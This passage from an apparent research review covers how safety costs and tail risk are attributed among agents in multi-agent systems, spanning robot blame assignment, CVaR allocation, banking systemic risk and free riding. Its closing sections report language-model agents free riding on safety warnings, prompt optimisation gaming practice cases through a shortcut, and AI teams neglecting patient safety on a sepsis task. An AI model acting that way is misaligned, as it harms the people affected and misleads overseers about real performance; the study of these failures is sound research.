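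Unlike the earlier version of the bridge, this one has a graded cost. The original cost jumps from 0 to 12, so it has no useful derivative, and SafeDiSTL needs a margin such as the amount of overload. The margin also removes the flat region, because a robot that leaves reduces the overload even when the bridge would still fall. This benefit comes from how the designer measures harm, so an equal split would provide it too.

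The cost can also go to the wrong agent because of timing. SafeDiSTL divides each new cost according to the agents' influence at the moment the violation reaches its new maximum. Suppose one robot shoves the payload towards an obstacle and lets go, and another is holding it when it hits. What the first robot does at that moment no longer affects the violation, so nearly all of the cost goes to the second. Each robot's critic can trace that robot's share of the cost back to its earlier actions, but the robot that gave the shove has only a small share to trace back.

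The shares also depend on the units of each robot's actions. If one robot's action is in centimetres and another's is in metres, the first robot's sensitivity is a hundred times smaller for the same physical effect. This doesn't matter for identical robots, but a mixed team would need a common scale.

SafeDiSTL needs to calculate derivatives through its simulator, which can be hard when there is a lot of physical contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the derivatives by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulator, which requires many more simulations. None of their tests used real robots.

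### RECON: side effects that arise only together

One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may cause no trouble, but several at once can block the corridor for human workers. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) address this kind of harm in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*. They assume that the robots' tasks don't interfere with each other and that a robot alone causes little or no harm.

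Each robot first plans the best way to do its own task. A central monitor then uses a model of the side effects to calculate the joint penalty for all the plans. If the penalty is too high, an algorithm called RECON divides it among the robots, and they plan again with their individual penalties included.

To measure what a robot contributed, RECON compares the real situation with others that differ only in features that the robot controls and that matter for the side effect. In the warehouse, it compares the actual penalty with what the penalty would be if the robot were carrying a smaller shelf. It keeps the robot's position the same, because moving the robot would mix the effect of the shelf with the effect of the location.

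Write $P$ for the joint penalty, $P_{\max}$ for the highest penalty possible in any situation, and $P_i^{\min}$ for the lowest penalty that robot $i$ could have achieved through the features it controls. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, RECON calculates

$$b_i = \tfrac12\big(P_{\max} + P - P_i^{\min}\big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,P$$

and charges robot $i$ the amount $B_i$. The charges add up to the joint penalty, and a robot that could have reduced the penalty more pays more.

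The formula can assign part of the penalty to an agent that couldn't have changed it. Suppose two robots receive a joint penalty of 10, the maximum. The first robot could have removed the whole penalty, and the second couldn't have changed it. Then $b_1 = 10$ and $b_2 = 5$, so the first robot's share is 6.67 and the second's is 3.33. A difference cost would assign them 10 and 0.

The reason is that $P_{\max}$ appears in every robot's score. It keeps the charges from becoming negative, but it also prevents any robot's charge from being more than twice another's, provided none was already doing the best it could. Smaller penalties are divided even more evenly. If the penalty were 1 and the maximum still 10, the two robots would be charged 0.52 and 0.48, although only one of them could have reduced the penalty.

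On the footbridge with $m = 2$ and three robots on the bridge, no robot is pivotal, and RECON would assign each of the four robots a cost of 3. Unlike a difference cost, this accounts for the whole loss, but it also penalizes the robot on the long route, which had no part in the loss.

### RECON's tests

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON on two small wheeled robots making deliveries indoors. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. The table shows how often the robots were in states with side effects.

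| Method | States with side effects |
|---|---|
| No attempt to avoid side effects | 40.3% |
| Difference reward | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward, which weighs a robot's own task against its effect on others | 46.8% |
| RECON with generalisation | 10.3% |

This is a large improvement, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the way RECON divides the penalty. Penalties calculated for the original plans don't cover situations that arise only after the robots change their plans. The version of RECON in this test used supervised learning to extend the penalties to new situations, and it also learned from the counterfactual comparisons. The difference reward was tested without either of these additions. It was also unusual because, according to its published formula, it compared each robot with the worst it could have done, whereas RECON uses the best.

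The simulations covered underwater robots carrying chemical samples past coral, robots cooking and cleaning in a kitchen, and robots moving shelves in a warehouse, with up to 100 robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested RECON without generalisation in these simulations, and it also had lower penalties than the difference reward and the considerate reward. Because this version did not use generalisation, its results are better evidence for the division itself. With 100 robots, it took about 4 minutes for the underwater task, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, somewhat longer than the difference reward in each case.

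In the main comparison, Rustagi and Saisubramanian ranked the robots by blame and changed the plans of only the top half, so the ranking mattered as well as the size of each robot's share of the penalty. This may have helped RECON, because the simulated penalties level off as more robots take part. Suppose the penalty is $\log(N+1)$ when $N$ robots carry large shelves, and the maximum of ten robots are doing so. Switching one of them to a small shelf reduces the penalty from 2.40 to 2.30. RECON's formula assigns each of these ten robots a share only about 4% larger than that of a robot that can't affect the penalty, but all ten still come first in the ranking.

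RECON also gives avoiding harm a lower priority than constrained training does. A constrained team has to stay within its budget even if it gets less work done. RECON's robots put their tasks first and use the penalties to choose among plans that are equally or nearly equally good for the task. If every good plan goes through the same narrow corridor, the robots will keep blocking it however high the penalty is.

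## Attributing rare and extreme losses

A limit on expected cost doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster. If the team could absorb the small losses but not the disaster, its designer needs to know which agents contribute most to the losses in the worst runs. These may not be the agents that contribute most to the average cost.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, face ten equally likely cases, and each agent's losses appear separately in the accounts.

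| | A | B | C | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of cases 1 to 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Case 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Case 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Mean over all ten cases | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Mean over cases 9 and 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

On average, A loses three times as much as B. In the worst two cases, B loses the most, and C's share of the team's loss rises from 9% to 20%. A designer who looked only at the averages would focus almost entirely on A.

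The team's figure of 10 in the last row is its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) for the worst 20% of outcomes. In general, let $\alpha$ be the chosen fraction and $q$ the smallest loss among the worst $\alpha$ of outcomes, which is 8 here. If there are no ties at $q$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = E[\,C \mid C \ge q\,]$$

When the team's loss is the sum of the agents' losses, $C = \sum_i C_i$, an agent's share is its own average loss in those same outcomes:

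$$RC_i = E[\,C_i \mid C \ge q\,]$$

The shares add up to the CVaR because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They can change a lot with $\alpha$. For the worst 10%, only case 10 counts, so A's share is 0 and the other two are 8 and 4.

### The Euler allocation

This division comes from finance, where banks use it to split the capital they hold against bad years among their business units. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, derives it by asking how total risk would respond if one unit grew slightly. Multiply each agent's losses by a factor $u_i$, and let $f(u)$ be the CVaR of $\sum_i u_i C_i$. Doubling every factor doubles the CVaR, and more generally $f(tu) = t f(u)$. Differentiating both sides by $t$ and setting $t$ and all the factors to 1 gives

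$$\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i} = f$$

This is Euler's theorem, and the slopes on the left are the Euler allocation. In the ten-case example, small changes in the factors leave cases 9 and 10 as the worst two, so

$$f(u) = \tfrac12\big[(6u_A + 2u_B) + (8u_B + 4u_C)\big] = 3u_A + 5u_B + 2u_C$$

The slopes are 3, 5 and 2, the same as the average losses in the table. They also match when losses are continuous, if the distribution is smooth enough.

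Tasche also gives a reason to prefer the slopes to other ways of dividing the risk. If a unit earns more relative to its assigned risk than the bank as a whole does, expanding that unit slightly should improve the bank's ratio of profit to risk. Only the slopes guarantee this whatever profits the units make.

Removing an agent's losses and measuring the change in risk can give a different answer from its Euler share. For the worst 10%, B's Euler share is 8, but without B's losses the worst case becomes case 9, where A loses 6. The team's CVaR falls from 12 to 6, so removal attributes only 6 to B. Removing C's losses lowers the CVaR by 4 and removing A's doesn't change it, so the three differences add up to 10 instead of 12. Tasche shows that for measures like CVaR, removal differences never exceed the Euler shares. This result doesn't apply to the footbridge, where difference costs could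 add up to three times the loss, because the bridge's loss isn't a sum of the robots' separate losses.

An agent's share also never exceeds the CVaR of its own losses. A's losses in its worst two cases average 4.5, but its share is 3 because its second-worst case falls outside the team's worst 20%. *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (2026) has agents minimise the average of these local CVaRs rather than the team's CVaR. If A cut its losses in cases 1 to 8 from 3 to 0, its local CVaR would fall from 4.5 to 3, but the team's worst 20% would still average 10.

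*Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes that shares can be negative when parts of a portfolio hedge each other, so that one gains when the others lose.

Gautier, Rigter and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Constrained Planning for Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Resources*, used these shares to plan for teams. Their algorithm starts with policies that ignore risk and estimates the team's CVaR and each agent's share by simulation. It picks the agent with the most risk per unit of expected reward, lowers that agent's allowed share slightly, and replans for that agent alone, treating the others' tail losses as constants. This is an approximation, but the algorithm re-estimates the whole team's CVaR after each change, so a poor approximation shouldn't lead it to accept policies that exceed the risk limit. It repeats these steps until the team's CVaR is within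 the limit. In a simulated maze, planning for all agents jointly ran out of time with more than two agents on a 5-by-5 grid. The new algorithm handled larger problems and came close to the best possible reward where the two methods could be compared. It assumes that the agents affect each other only through the limit on their total cost.

### When the loss does not split

If the footbridge falls and the repair costs 12, no robot has an individual loss to enter in the table. An accountant could charge the robots on the bridge equally or charge only the last to arrive, and the Euler allocation would produce precise-looking shares either way. Tasche points out that the argument for the slopes depends heavily on the total being a sum of individual losses.

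Separate accounts don't solve the problem if agents affect each other's losses. For example, B may have lost 8 in case 10 because A had blocked the exit. A's share for that case would still be zero, because the Euler allocation assigns each loss to the agent that bore it, whether or not that agent caused it.

Finding the cause requires a counterfactual comparison of tails. Let $\pi$ be the team's joint policy and $d_i$ a default policy for agent $i$, such as always taking the long route. Then

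$$T_i = \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C \text{ under } \pi) - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C \text{ under } d_i, \pi_{-i})$$

To calculate this, a designer must be able to re-run the team with one agent replaced and let the others respond. The designer must also identify the worst runs separately for each version of the team, because the replacement may prevent some disasters and cause others.

The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent $i$'s real policy, so $T_i$ is aligned with the team's CVaR just as a difference cost is aligned with the shared cost. Euler shares lack this property. Suppose there are two equally likely cases and only the worse one counts. In the first, A loses 10 and B loses 0, and in the second, A loses 0 and B loses 9. If A changes its behaviour so that it loses 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, its share falls from 10 to 2, but the team's worst loss rises from 10 to 11.

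The comparison can still be flat. Suppose the bridge fails when two or more robots cross it ($m = 2$), and each of four robots independently takes the shortcut 10% of the time. The bridge then falls in 5.2% of runs, or 2.8% if one robot always takes the long route.

| Worst fraction | CVaR, real team | CVaR, one robot replaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.28 | 3.36 | 2.92 |
| 1% | 12 | 12 | 0 |

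Replacing the robot nearly halves the number of collapses, but the worst 1% of runs consists entirely of collapses either way. When a disaster has a fixed size, CVaR no longer depends on its frequency once that frequency exceeds $\alpha$. The four robots' differences also don't add up to the total. For the worst 10% of runs, they sum to 11.7, nearly twice the CVaR.

### Systemic risk in banking

Bank regulators have a similar problem, because the failures that matter most to them happen together. *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2010) divides a banking system's tail risk among its banks using Shapley values, which average the risk each bank adds to every possible group of the others. The paper compares two ways of measuring a group's risk.

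One is the group's average loss in the worst outcomes for the whole system. A bank then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value equals its Euler share. Tarashev and colleagues call this the bank's participation in systemic events. The alternative is to find each group's own worst outcomes, which gives what they call the bank's contribution. Applied to agents A, B and C, the two methods give:

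| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 20%, participation | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Worst 20%, contribution | 3.5 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Worst 10%, participation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Worst 10%, contribution | 2.33 | 6.33 | 3.33 | 12 |

For the worst 10% of cases, A has a positive contribution even though A loses nothing in the team's worst case, because the worst case for groups without B is case 9, where A loses 6.

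The methods can give very different results. In one example from Tarashev and colleagues, five small banks each make up 7% of the system and five large ones 13% each. The risk measure is value-at-risk, here the loss that the system exceeds with probability 0.1%. When the banks' fortunes are moderately correlated, this loss corresponds to two large banks failing, so the large banks have 100% of the participation. When the correlation is somewhat higher, it corresponds to four small banks failing, so the small banks have 100%. Between the two cases, the large banks' contribution rises only from 66% to 72%.

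CVaR averages over the whole tail, so its shares are less erratic, but participation and contribution can still rank banks differently. In another example, bank C is the most likely to fail but usually fails alone, while bank D tends to fail along with others. C has slightly more participation (26% against 25%), but D has the larger contribution (27% against 20%). Removing D also lowers the system's CVaR much more than removing C does. Tarashev and colleagues recommend participation for setting fair insurance premiums and contribution for rules meant to reduce systemic risk, which is also the aim of a designer who wants a safer team.

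*Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) proves that, all else equal, a bank's contribution to system-wide risk rises faster than its size. In a system where large banks were between five and six times the size of small ones, each large bank contributed about 18 times as much. The same reasoning suggests that an agent capable of very large losses may need a stricter limit than its size alone would imply.

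These calculations leave out contagion, where one bank's failure brings down another. Without contagion, a group's loss is the sum of its members' losses, so one set of simulated outcomes works for every group. If agents respond to each other, each group would need its own simulation.

### RiskQ: separate choices and the team's tail

Tail risk also makes it harder for agents to choose actions when they act on their own information. Suppose two robots each choose a depot for the night. Depot X floods on 10% of nights, and each robot there loses 10. Depot Y floods on a different 10% of nights, and each robot there loses 10.5. A robot that considers only its own worst 10% of nights chooses X. If both choose X, the team loses 20 on its worst 10% of nights, but if they split up, it loses only 10.5.

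Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, worked on this problem within value factorisation, the family of methods that includes QMIX. They wanted agents' separate choices to agree with the team's best joint choice under a risk measure $\psi$, such as CVaR:

$$\arg\max_{a}\, \psi[Z(a)] = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} \psi[Z_1(a_1)],\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} \psi[Z_n(a_n)]\big)$$

Here $Z$ is the distribution of the team's return, and $Z_i$ is agent $i$'s own learned distribution. Shen and colleagues call this condition Risk-sensitive Individual-Global-Max, or RIGM. They prove that several earlier methods don't guarantee it, partly because tail measures of separate quantities don't generally add up to the tail measure of their sum.

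RiskQ meets the condition by modeling each percentile of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' percentiles at the same level, with no negative weights. The team's 10th percentile, for example, is a weighted sum of the agents' 10th percentiles. CVaR is an average of low percentiles, so an agent that picks the action with the best CVaR for itself also improves the team's CVaR in the model.

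The guarantee therefore applies to the model, which may not fit the real team. In the depot example, robot 2 should choose Y if robot 1 chooses X, and X if robot 1 chooses Y. A sum with fixed weights gives robot 2 the same preference in both cases, so it can't represent all four outcomes correctly. The learned distributions also don't measure what each agent contributed to a loss.

RiskQ reached the best possible performance on two maps where a pair of agents had to avoid a cliff, and it was the fastest to learn to avoid crashes in a car-following game. In StarCraft II, it had the highest win rate in three versions designed to make other agents' behaviour risky. Performance dropped sharply when about half the agents used a different risk measure from the rest. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence for RIGM, but the change also gave those agents a different goal, so the test doesn't isolate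 the effect of RIGM. More flexible versions of the model did worse than the simple weighted sum.

Later work has reused the condition. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to MAPPO to coordinate small electricity grids. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, applies it to safety costs and limits the CVaR of those costs. The method assumes that the costs satisfy RIGM, but the costs in the depot example would not if each robot judged only its own losses.

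On six simulated robot tasks with speed limits, the method earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and stayed within the cost limits. In most of the tasks, it also had lower costs than a version of the method that limited expected cost. But the main comparison uses average cost per episode, so it doesn't show whether the worst episodes became less severe.

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) addresses the related design problem of choosing a sequence of agents for a workflow to minimize the tail of the total loss. Its method treats the agents' losses as independent, though in experiments it tolerated a reasonable amount of correlation. Strong correlation would matter more. If two agents each fail in 1% of runs, they fail together in 1 of 10,000 runs when their failures are independent, but in 1 of 100 when the failures have the same cause.

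### How many episodes a rare disaster takes

Suppose a disaster happens in one episode out of 1,000. A designer needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and many more to compare agents. Say each disaster's loss falls entirely on either agent A or agent B, and on A 60% of the time. About three disasters will happen in 3,000 episodes, and all three would fall on the same agent a quarter of the time even if the true split were 50–50. The designer needs about 194 disasters, or 194,000 episodes, for an 80% chance of showing that the split is uneven at the usual 5% significance level.

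Counterfactual comparisons can require even more episodes. If replacing an agent would cut the disaster rate by a fifth, detecting that reduction to the same standard takes about 350,000 episodes with the agent and another 350,000 without it. A simulator that can repeat each episode with the same random events reduces this to about 40,000 pairs of episodes, provided the replacement never causes a new disaster. Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every group of agents. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, so running 100,000 episodes for each would total more than 100 million.

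Published methods mostly use a much larger share of the worst outcomes. Gautier and colleagues looked at the worst 5% of runs and simulated until they had 1,000 of them, which takes about 20,000 runs per estimate. Only about 20 of those 1,000 runs would contain a one-in-a-thousand disaster. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives bad episodes extra weight within each training batch. Weighting can't help if the disaster didn't occur in the batch, and about 90% of 100-episode batches would contain no one-in-a-thousand disaster.

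Tasche reports that earlier researchers found estimates of CVaR shares very volatile, and that others dealt with this by importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and giving those runs less weight. If the simulator raises the disaster rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10 and each disaster is given a weight of one hundredth, collecting the 194 disasters takes about 1,940 episodes. But the designer must already know which conditions lead to disaster, so the method can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

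### Why tail risk does not break into steps

The expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses at each step, so a learner can penalize an agent for each loss as it occurs. CVaR depends on how the total losses of whole runs compare, so whether a loss at one step counts toward it depends on what the team loses before and after that step.

Suppose a storm hits a delivery team in 10% of runs, and the team immediately loses 10 when it does. Whether or not the storm hits, the team must then go home by road or by ferry. Taking the road always loses 2. Taking the ferry usually loses nothing but has a 10% chance of losing 9, for an average loss of 0.9.

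Before setting out, the team plans for its worst 10% of runs, which are the storm runs because the total loss without a storm is never more than 9. Taking the ferry after a storm is the better plan, with a CVaR of 10.9 compared with 12 for the road. Once a storm has hit, a team that recalculates the worst 10% of what could still happen compares a loss of 9 by ferry with 2 by road, and switches to the road. The switch raises the CVaR of the original plan from 10.9 to 12, and this conflict between the plan and the later choice is called time inconsistency.

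The example also rules out a fixed penalty for each step. Taking the road adds 2 to the total in every run, but this affects the CVaR only after a storm. SafeDiSTL can spread a run's worst violation over its steps because the worst violation so far is known at every step. With CVaR, the learner also needs a threshold that depends on all the other runs.

The usual solution uses another formula for CVaR:

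$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\beta \Big\{ \beta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, E[\max(0,\, C - \beta)] \Big\}$$

Once $\beta$ is fixed, only losses above it matter, and a learner that tracks its accumulated loss can plan one step at a time. The right $\beta$ depends on the policy, so Gautier and colleagues alternate between planning for a guessed threshold and correcting the guess. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that tracking the accumulated loss usually leaves the learner with sparse rewards. Their formulation provides a reward at every step, but it is for a single decision-maker. A team would need to track the loss accumulated by all its members, which an agent acting on local information may not know.

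A central learner can track the whole team's cost so far, but the number of combinations it must learn about grows quickly with each added agent. *Risk-Aware Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cheng, 2026) trained one learner to control a fleet of simulated taxis under a limit on cost in the worst 10% of shifts. The learner stored its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each combination of time, taxi positions, cost so far and actions. It met the test criteria with one taxi and with two, but failed in all five training runs with three. The same amount of training gave each entry about 2,200 updates on average with one taxi, 54 with two and 1.5 with three.

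Cheng proposed giving each taxi its own learner and its own penalty for harm, based on the taxi's Euler share, but did not test this. All the taxis would use the same record of recent shifts to decide which shifts count as the worst. Cheng's central learner kept 8,000 shifts. With a record of that size, each share would be averaged over about 800 shifts for the worst 10%, but over only eight for the worst 0.1%.

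## Free riding and gaming under shared and individual signals

If each taxi learned only from its own share of the fleet's worst losses, a precaution that mostly protected other taxis would barely lower its own penalty. The taxi would have little reason to take it, even if doing so would leave the fleet much better off overall. Economists call it free riding when someone leaves a burdensome task to others but shares in the benefit.

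Suppose four robots can each inspect one of the footbridge's four cables. A robot loses 1 in time by inspecting a cable and lowers the team's expected loss by 3. If all four inspect, they lose 4 in time and avoid an expected loss of 12. But a robot that bears a quarter of the team's loss gains only 0.75 from its own inspection, so it does better to skip it. If all four skip, each saves 1 in time but bears 3 more in expected loss.

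The problem worsens as the team grows, because each agent's share shrinks. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, recounts Bengt Holmström's 1982 proof that when nobody can observe individual effort and the shares must add up to what the team produces, generally no sharing rule leads everyone to make the effort that is best for the team. If the shares are fixed percentages, the reason is that a robot makes every inspection that is worthwhile for the team only if it bears 100% of any change in the loss, and four robots would then bear 400% in total.

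A team signal can penalize every robot for the whole loss because nobody has to pay the penalties. Billing each party for the full cost of a repair would be unacceptable, but in training the full penalty gives each robot the right incentive to prevent the loss.

### The collective-risk dilemma

In a collective-risk dilemma, players pay into a common fund, and if it falls short of a target, they suffer a loss with some probability. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game in an experiment with people. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later repeated part of the experiment, describes its design. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player could contribute €0, €2 or €4. The target was €120, or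 €20 per player. If the group reached it, the players kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If not, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.

Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it. Some of these failures make sense, as each player's expected final holdings show:

| Probability of loss if the group falls short | Everyone contributes €20 | Nobody contributes |
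|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

The group gains by reaching the target only when the risk is 90%. Contributions rose with the risk, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that most groups fell short by a small margin. A narrow miss leaves players worse off than a larger shortfall would. If a group at 90% collects €114, the average player has €21 left and can expect to keep €2.10, about half as much as if nobody had contributed.

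When the risk of loss is 90%, a group with just enough contributors is stable. If five players contribute €20 each, the sixth keeps €20 by also contributing €20 but can expect only €4 by contributing nothing. A group in which nobody contributes is also stable, because no player can reach €120 alone. As in the footbridge example, a player's effort matters only when it decides whether the group succeeds.

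*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* presents experimental evidence that players usually cooperate when they know where a dangerous threshold lies, but that cooperation collapses when they don't. A variation on the €120 game shows why. Suppose the group has collected €120, but the target could be anywhere from €100 to €140. One more euro raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, which adds €2.25 to the other five players' combined expected payoff but lowers the contributor's by about 12 cents. If the target were known to be €120 and the fund held €119, giving the last euro would raise the contributor's expected payoff by €17.90.

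The same uncertainty can help agents trained on the whole loss. If the bridge's threshold in each run is equally likely to be one, two, three or four robots, each robot on the bridge adds 3 to the expected loss regardless of how many others are there, so the expected loss has no flat regions.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which letting players share their feelings and expectations improved results but didn't change the behaviour of committed free riders.

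### Learners with unequal risks

In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) replaced the human players with 200 simulated learning agents. The simulation repeatedly draws six agents at random to play. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and contributes either 0.1 or nothing, and three contributors are enough to avert the disaster. If fewer contribute, each agent faces its own risk of losing 70% of its remaining wealth. Agents observe only their own actions and payoffs, and they more often repeat actions that have earned higher payoffs.

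Merhej and colleagues varied how evenly the risk was spread while keeping the average at 50%. In the most extreme case, half of the agents were certain to suffer the loss if their group fell short, and the other half faced no risk.

| Population | Groups that reached the target | How often agents contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 50% risk | 80% | 60% |
| Half at 100% risk, half at none | 27% | 58% (high risk), almost never (no risk) |
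| The same, with payments between agents | 96% | about 50% (high risk), always (no risk) |

In the last row, whenever a group succeeded, each high-risk agent paid 0.2 into a pool that the contributing no-risk agents divided equally. High-risk agents ended with 72% of their starting wealth instead of 49%, and no-risk agents with 109% instead of 100%.

Merhej and colleagues point out that the no-risk agents were indifferent rather than free riding, because they got no benefit from the others' contributions. This distinction matters for safety costs because an agent whose signal leaves out a harm has no reason to prevent it, and dividing the agent's own losses more accurately won't give it one.

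They also say that, at every risk level they tested, any single agent would have done best by not contributing. For agents that all face a 50% risk, the reported figures support this only if "best" means highest expected wealth. When the others contribute 60% of the time, an agent is pivotal in 23% of games, and contributing lowers its expected wealth slightly, from 0.889 to 0.873. But the agents learned from the logarithm of their wealth, which gives large losses more weight. Contributing was better by that measure, so the agents' cooperation may need no special explanation.

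### Bearing part of the loss or all of it

Each of these agents learned only from its own wealth. A member of a trained team usually learns from the whole team's outcome, which changes what it should do. With everyone at 50% risk, an agent that maximises its own expected wealth should contribute if its chance of being pivotal is above roughly 21% to 29%, depending on whether the group would fail or succeed when the agent is not pivotal. If it maximises the expected wealth of all six players, a chance of 3% to 5% is enough.

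A team member trained on the whole loss therefore has no incentive to free ride, but it may still behave like a free rider because it can't detect the effect of its own effort. Suppose 100 robots inspect 100 cables, with the same costs and benefits as before, and each of the others inspects half the time. A robot that learns from its own inspection cost and the team's whole loss gains 2 by inspecting. The other robots' choices make its signal vary with a standard deviation of about 15, so it would need nearly 900 runs of each choice to detect that gain reliably. A robot that bears one-hundredth of the loss has a much less noisy signal and soon learns not to inspect, because inspecting leaves it 0.97 worse off even though the team as a whole gains 2.

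A difference cost solves both problems here because it charges each robot the full 3 for a missed inspection and removes the other robots' effect. As before, it wouldn't help if no single robot were pivotal.

### Paying to warn another agent

Language models can respond to incentives without further training, because a prompt can describe the payoffs. Malenfant tested this with a game for two or more agents. In the two-agent version, each agent must choose among several options whose values are visible. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or skip it and take a penalty of 0.10 to learn the other's unsafe option and post a warning. An agent gets 0.15 if its final choice is the best safe option and another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly.

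If warnings work and unwarned agents choose wrongly, an agent's payoffs are:

| | The other agent investigates | The other agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Answer the easy question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both investigate, but an agent should risk investigating only if it is more than 90% sure the other will too. If investigating reduces an agent's reward by between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair still does better when both investigate, but each agent does even better when only the other investigates.

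At the original cost of 0.10, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always investigated, and its teams always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 teams succeeded 78% of the time and Muse Spark 1.1 teams 22%. Claude Fable 5 investigated in 27% of cases, and its teams never succeeded. Sol also resisted free riding to some extent, investigating in 78% and 80% of cases at costs of 0.20 and 0.25, where an agent does better by free riding. At 0.40, where investigating no longer benefits even the pair, it investigated in only 4% of cases.

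A second experiment tested Holmström's argument more directly. The other agent followed a script and always investigated, and Malenfant varied the tested agent's share of the team reward, $\alpha$, without changing the total. At an investigation cost of $k$, investigating pays for the tested agent only if

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never investigated just below the boundary and always did just above it, although investigating would have helped the team in both cases. Opus also switched near the boundary, but over the whole experiment it investigated in 46% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. Fable did so in 98% of them. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in some of their explanations they acknowledged the loss to themselves but put the other agent's safety first. A model can therefore understand an incentive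 to free ride without acting on it. However, these models were only told the payoffs, and reinforcement learning on the same payoffs could make them more likely to free ride.

### Success without the warning

Malenfant also used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. With the new prompts, Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its rate of investigation fell from 51% to 0.3%. The most valuable option in the practice cases was always the unsafe one, so GEPA simply wrote prompts with instructions to avoid it. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this link, and to zero when the least valuable option became the unsafe one. With the original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89% of the first set of altered cases and 100% of the second.

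Crediting each investigation for its effect on the team wouldn't have prevented this. Once an agent knows the shortcut, a warning really does add nothing in the practice cases, so a difference reward for investigating would be negative after costs. Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, changes the cases as well as the credit. It builds sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no shortcut can work in all of them. Write $h$ for the hidden unsafe options and $R$ for the team's score. If the agent investigates in every version, its credit is

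$$\max\Big(0,\ \min_h\big[R(\text{investigate}, h) - R(\text{best alternative}, h)\big]\Big)$$

The alternative is the best result the team could have reached if the agent had answered its easy question instead. Taking the minimum means that investigating must help in every version.

With prompts chosen this way, Muse investigated and succeeded every time, including in the altered cases. But investigating had become a habit. When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, investigating improved the outcome in only 7% of cases, because the agents would usually have chosen correctly without a warning. Training with a signal that measures contribution can produce behaviour that contributes little once conditions change.

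### Diffusion of responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026), teams of agents neglect safety even though no agent gains by leaving it to the others. The researchers gave software tasks either to one Claude model or to a team of nine copies, with one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

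The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's results on one task therefore did not reliably predict how a team would do on another.

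Srinivasan and colleagues examined whether diffusion of responsibility explained these gaps, meaning that agents in a team fail to prevent a harm they would have prevented alone. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Differences in these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, and the latter was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis results but a weak one for the news results. Even the 84% does not prove cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them.

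They also tried several remedies. The table shows how much each raised the safety score above an ordinary team's, in percentage points averaged over five models.

| Setup | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
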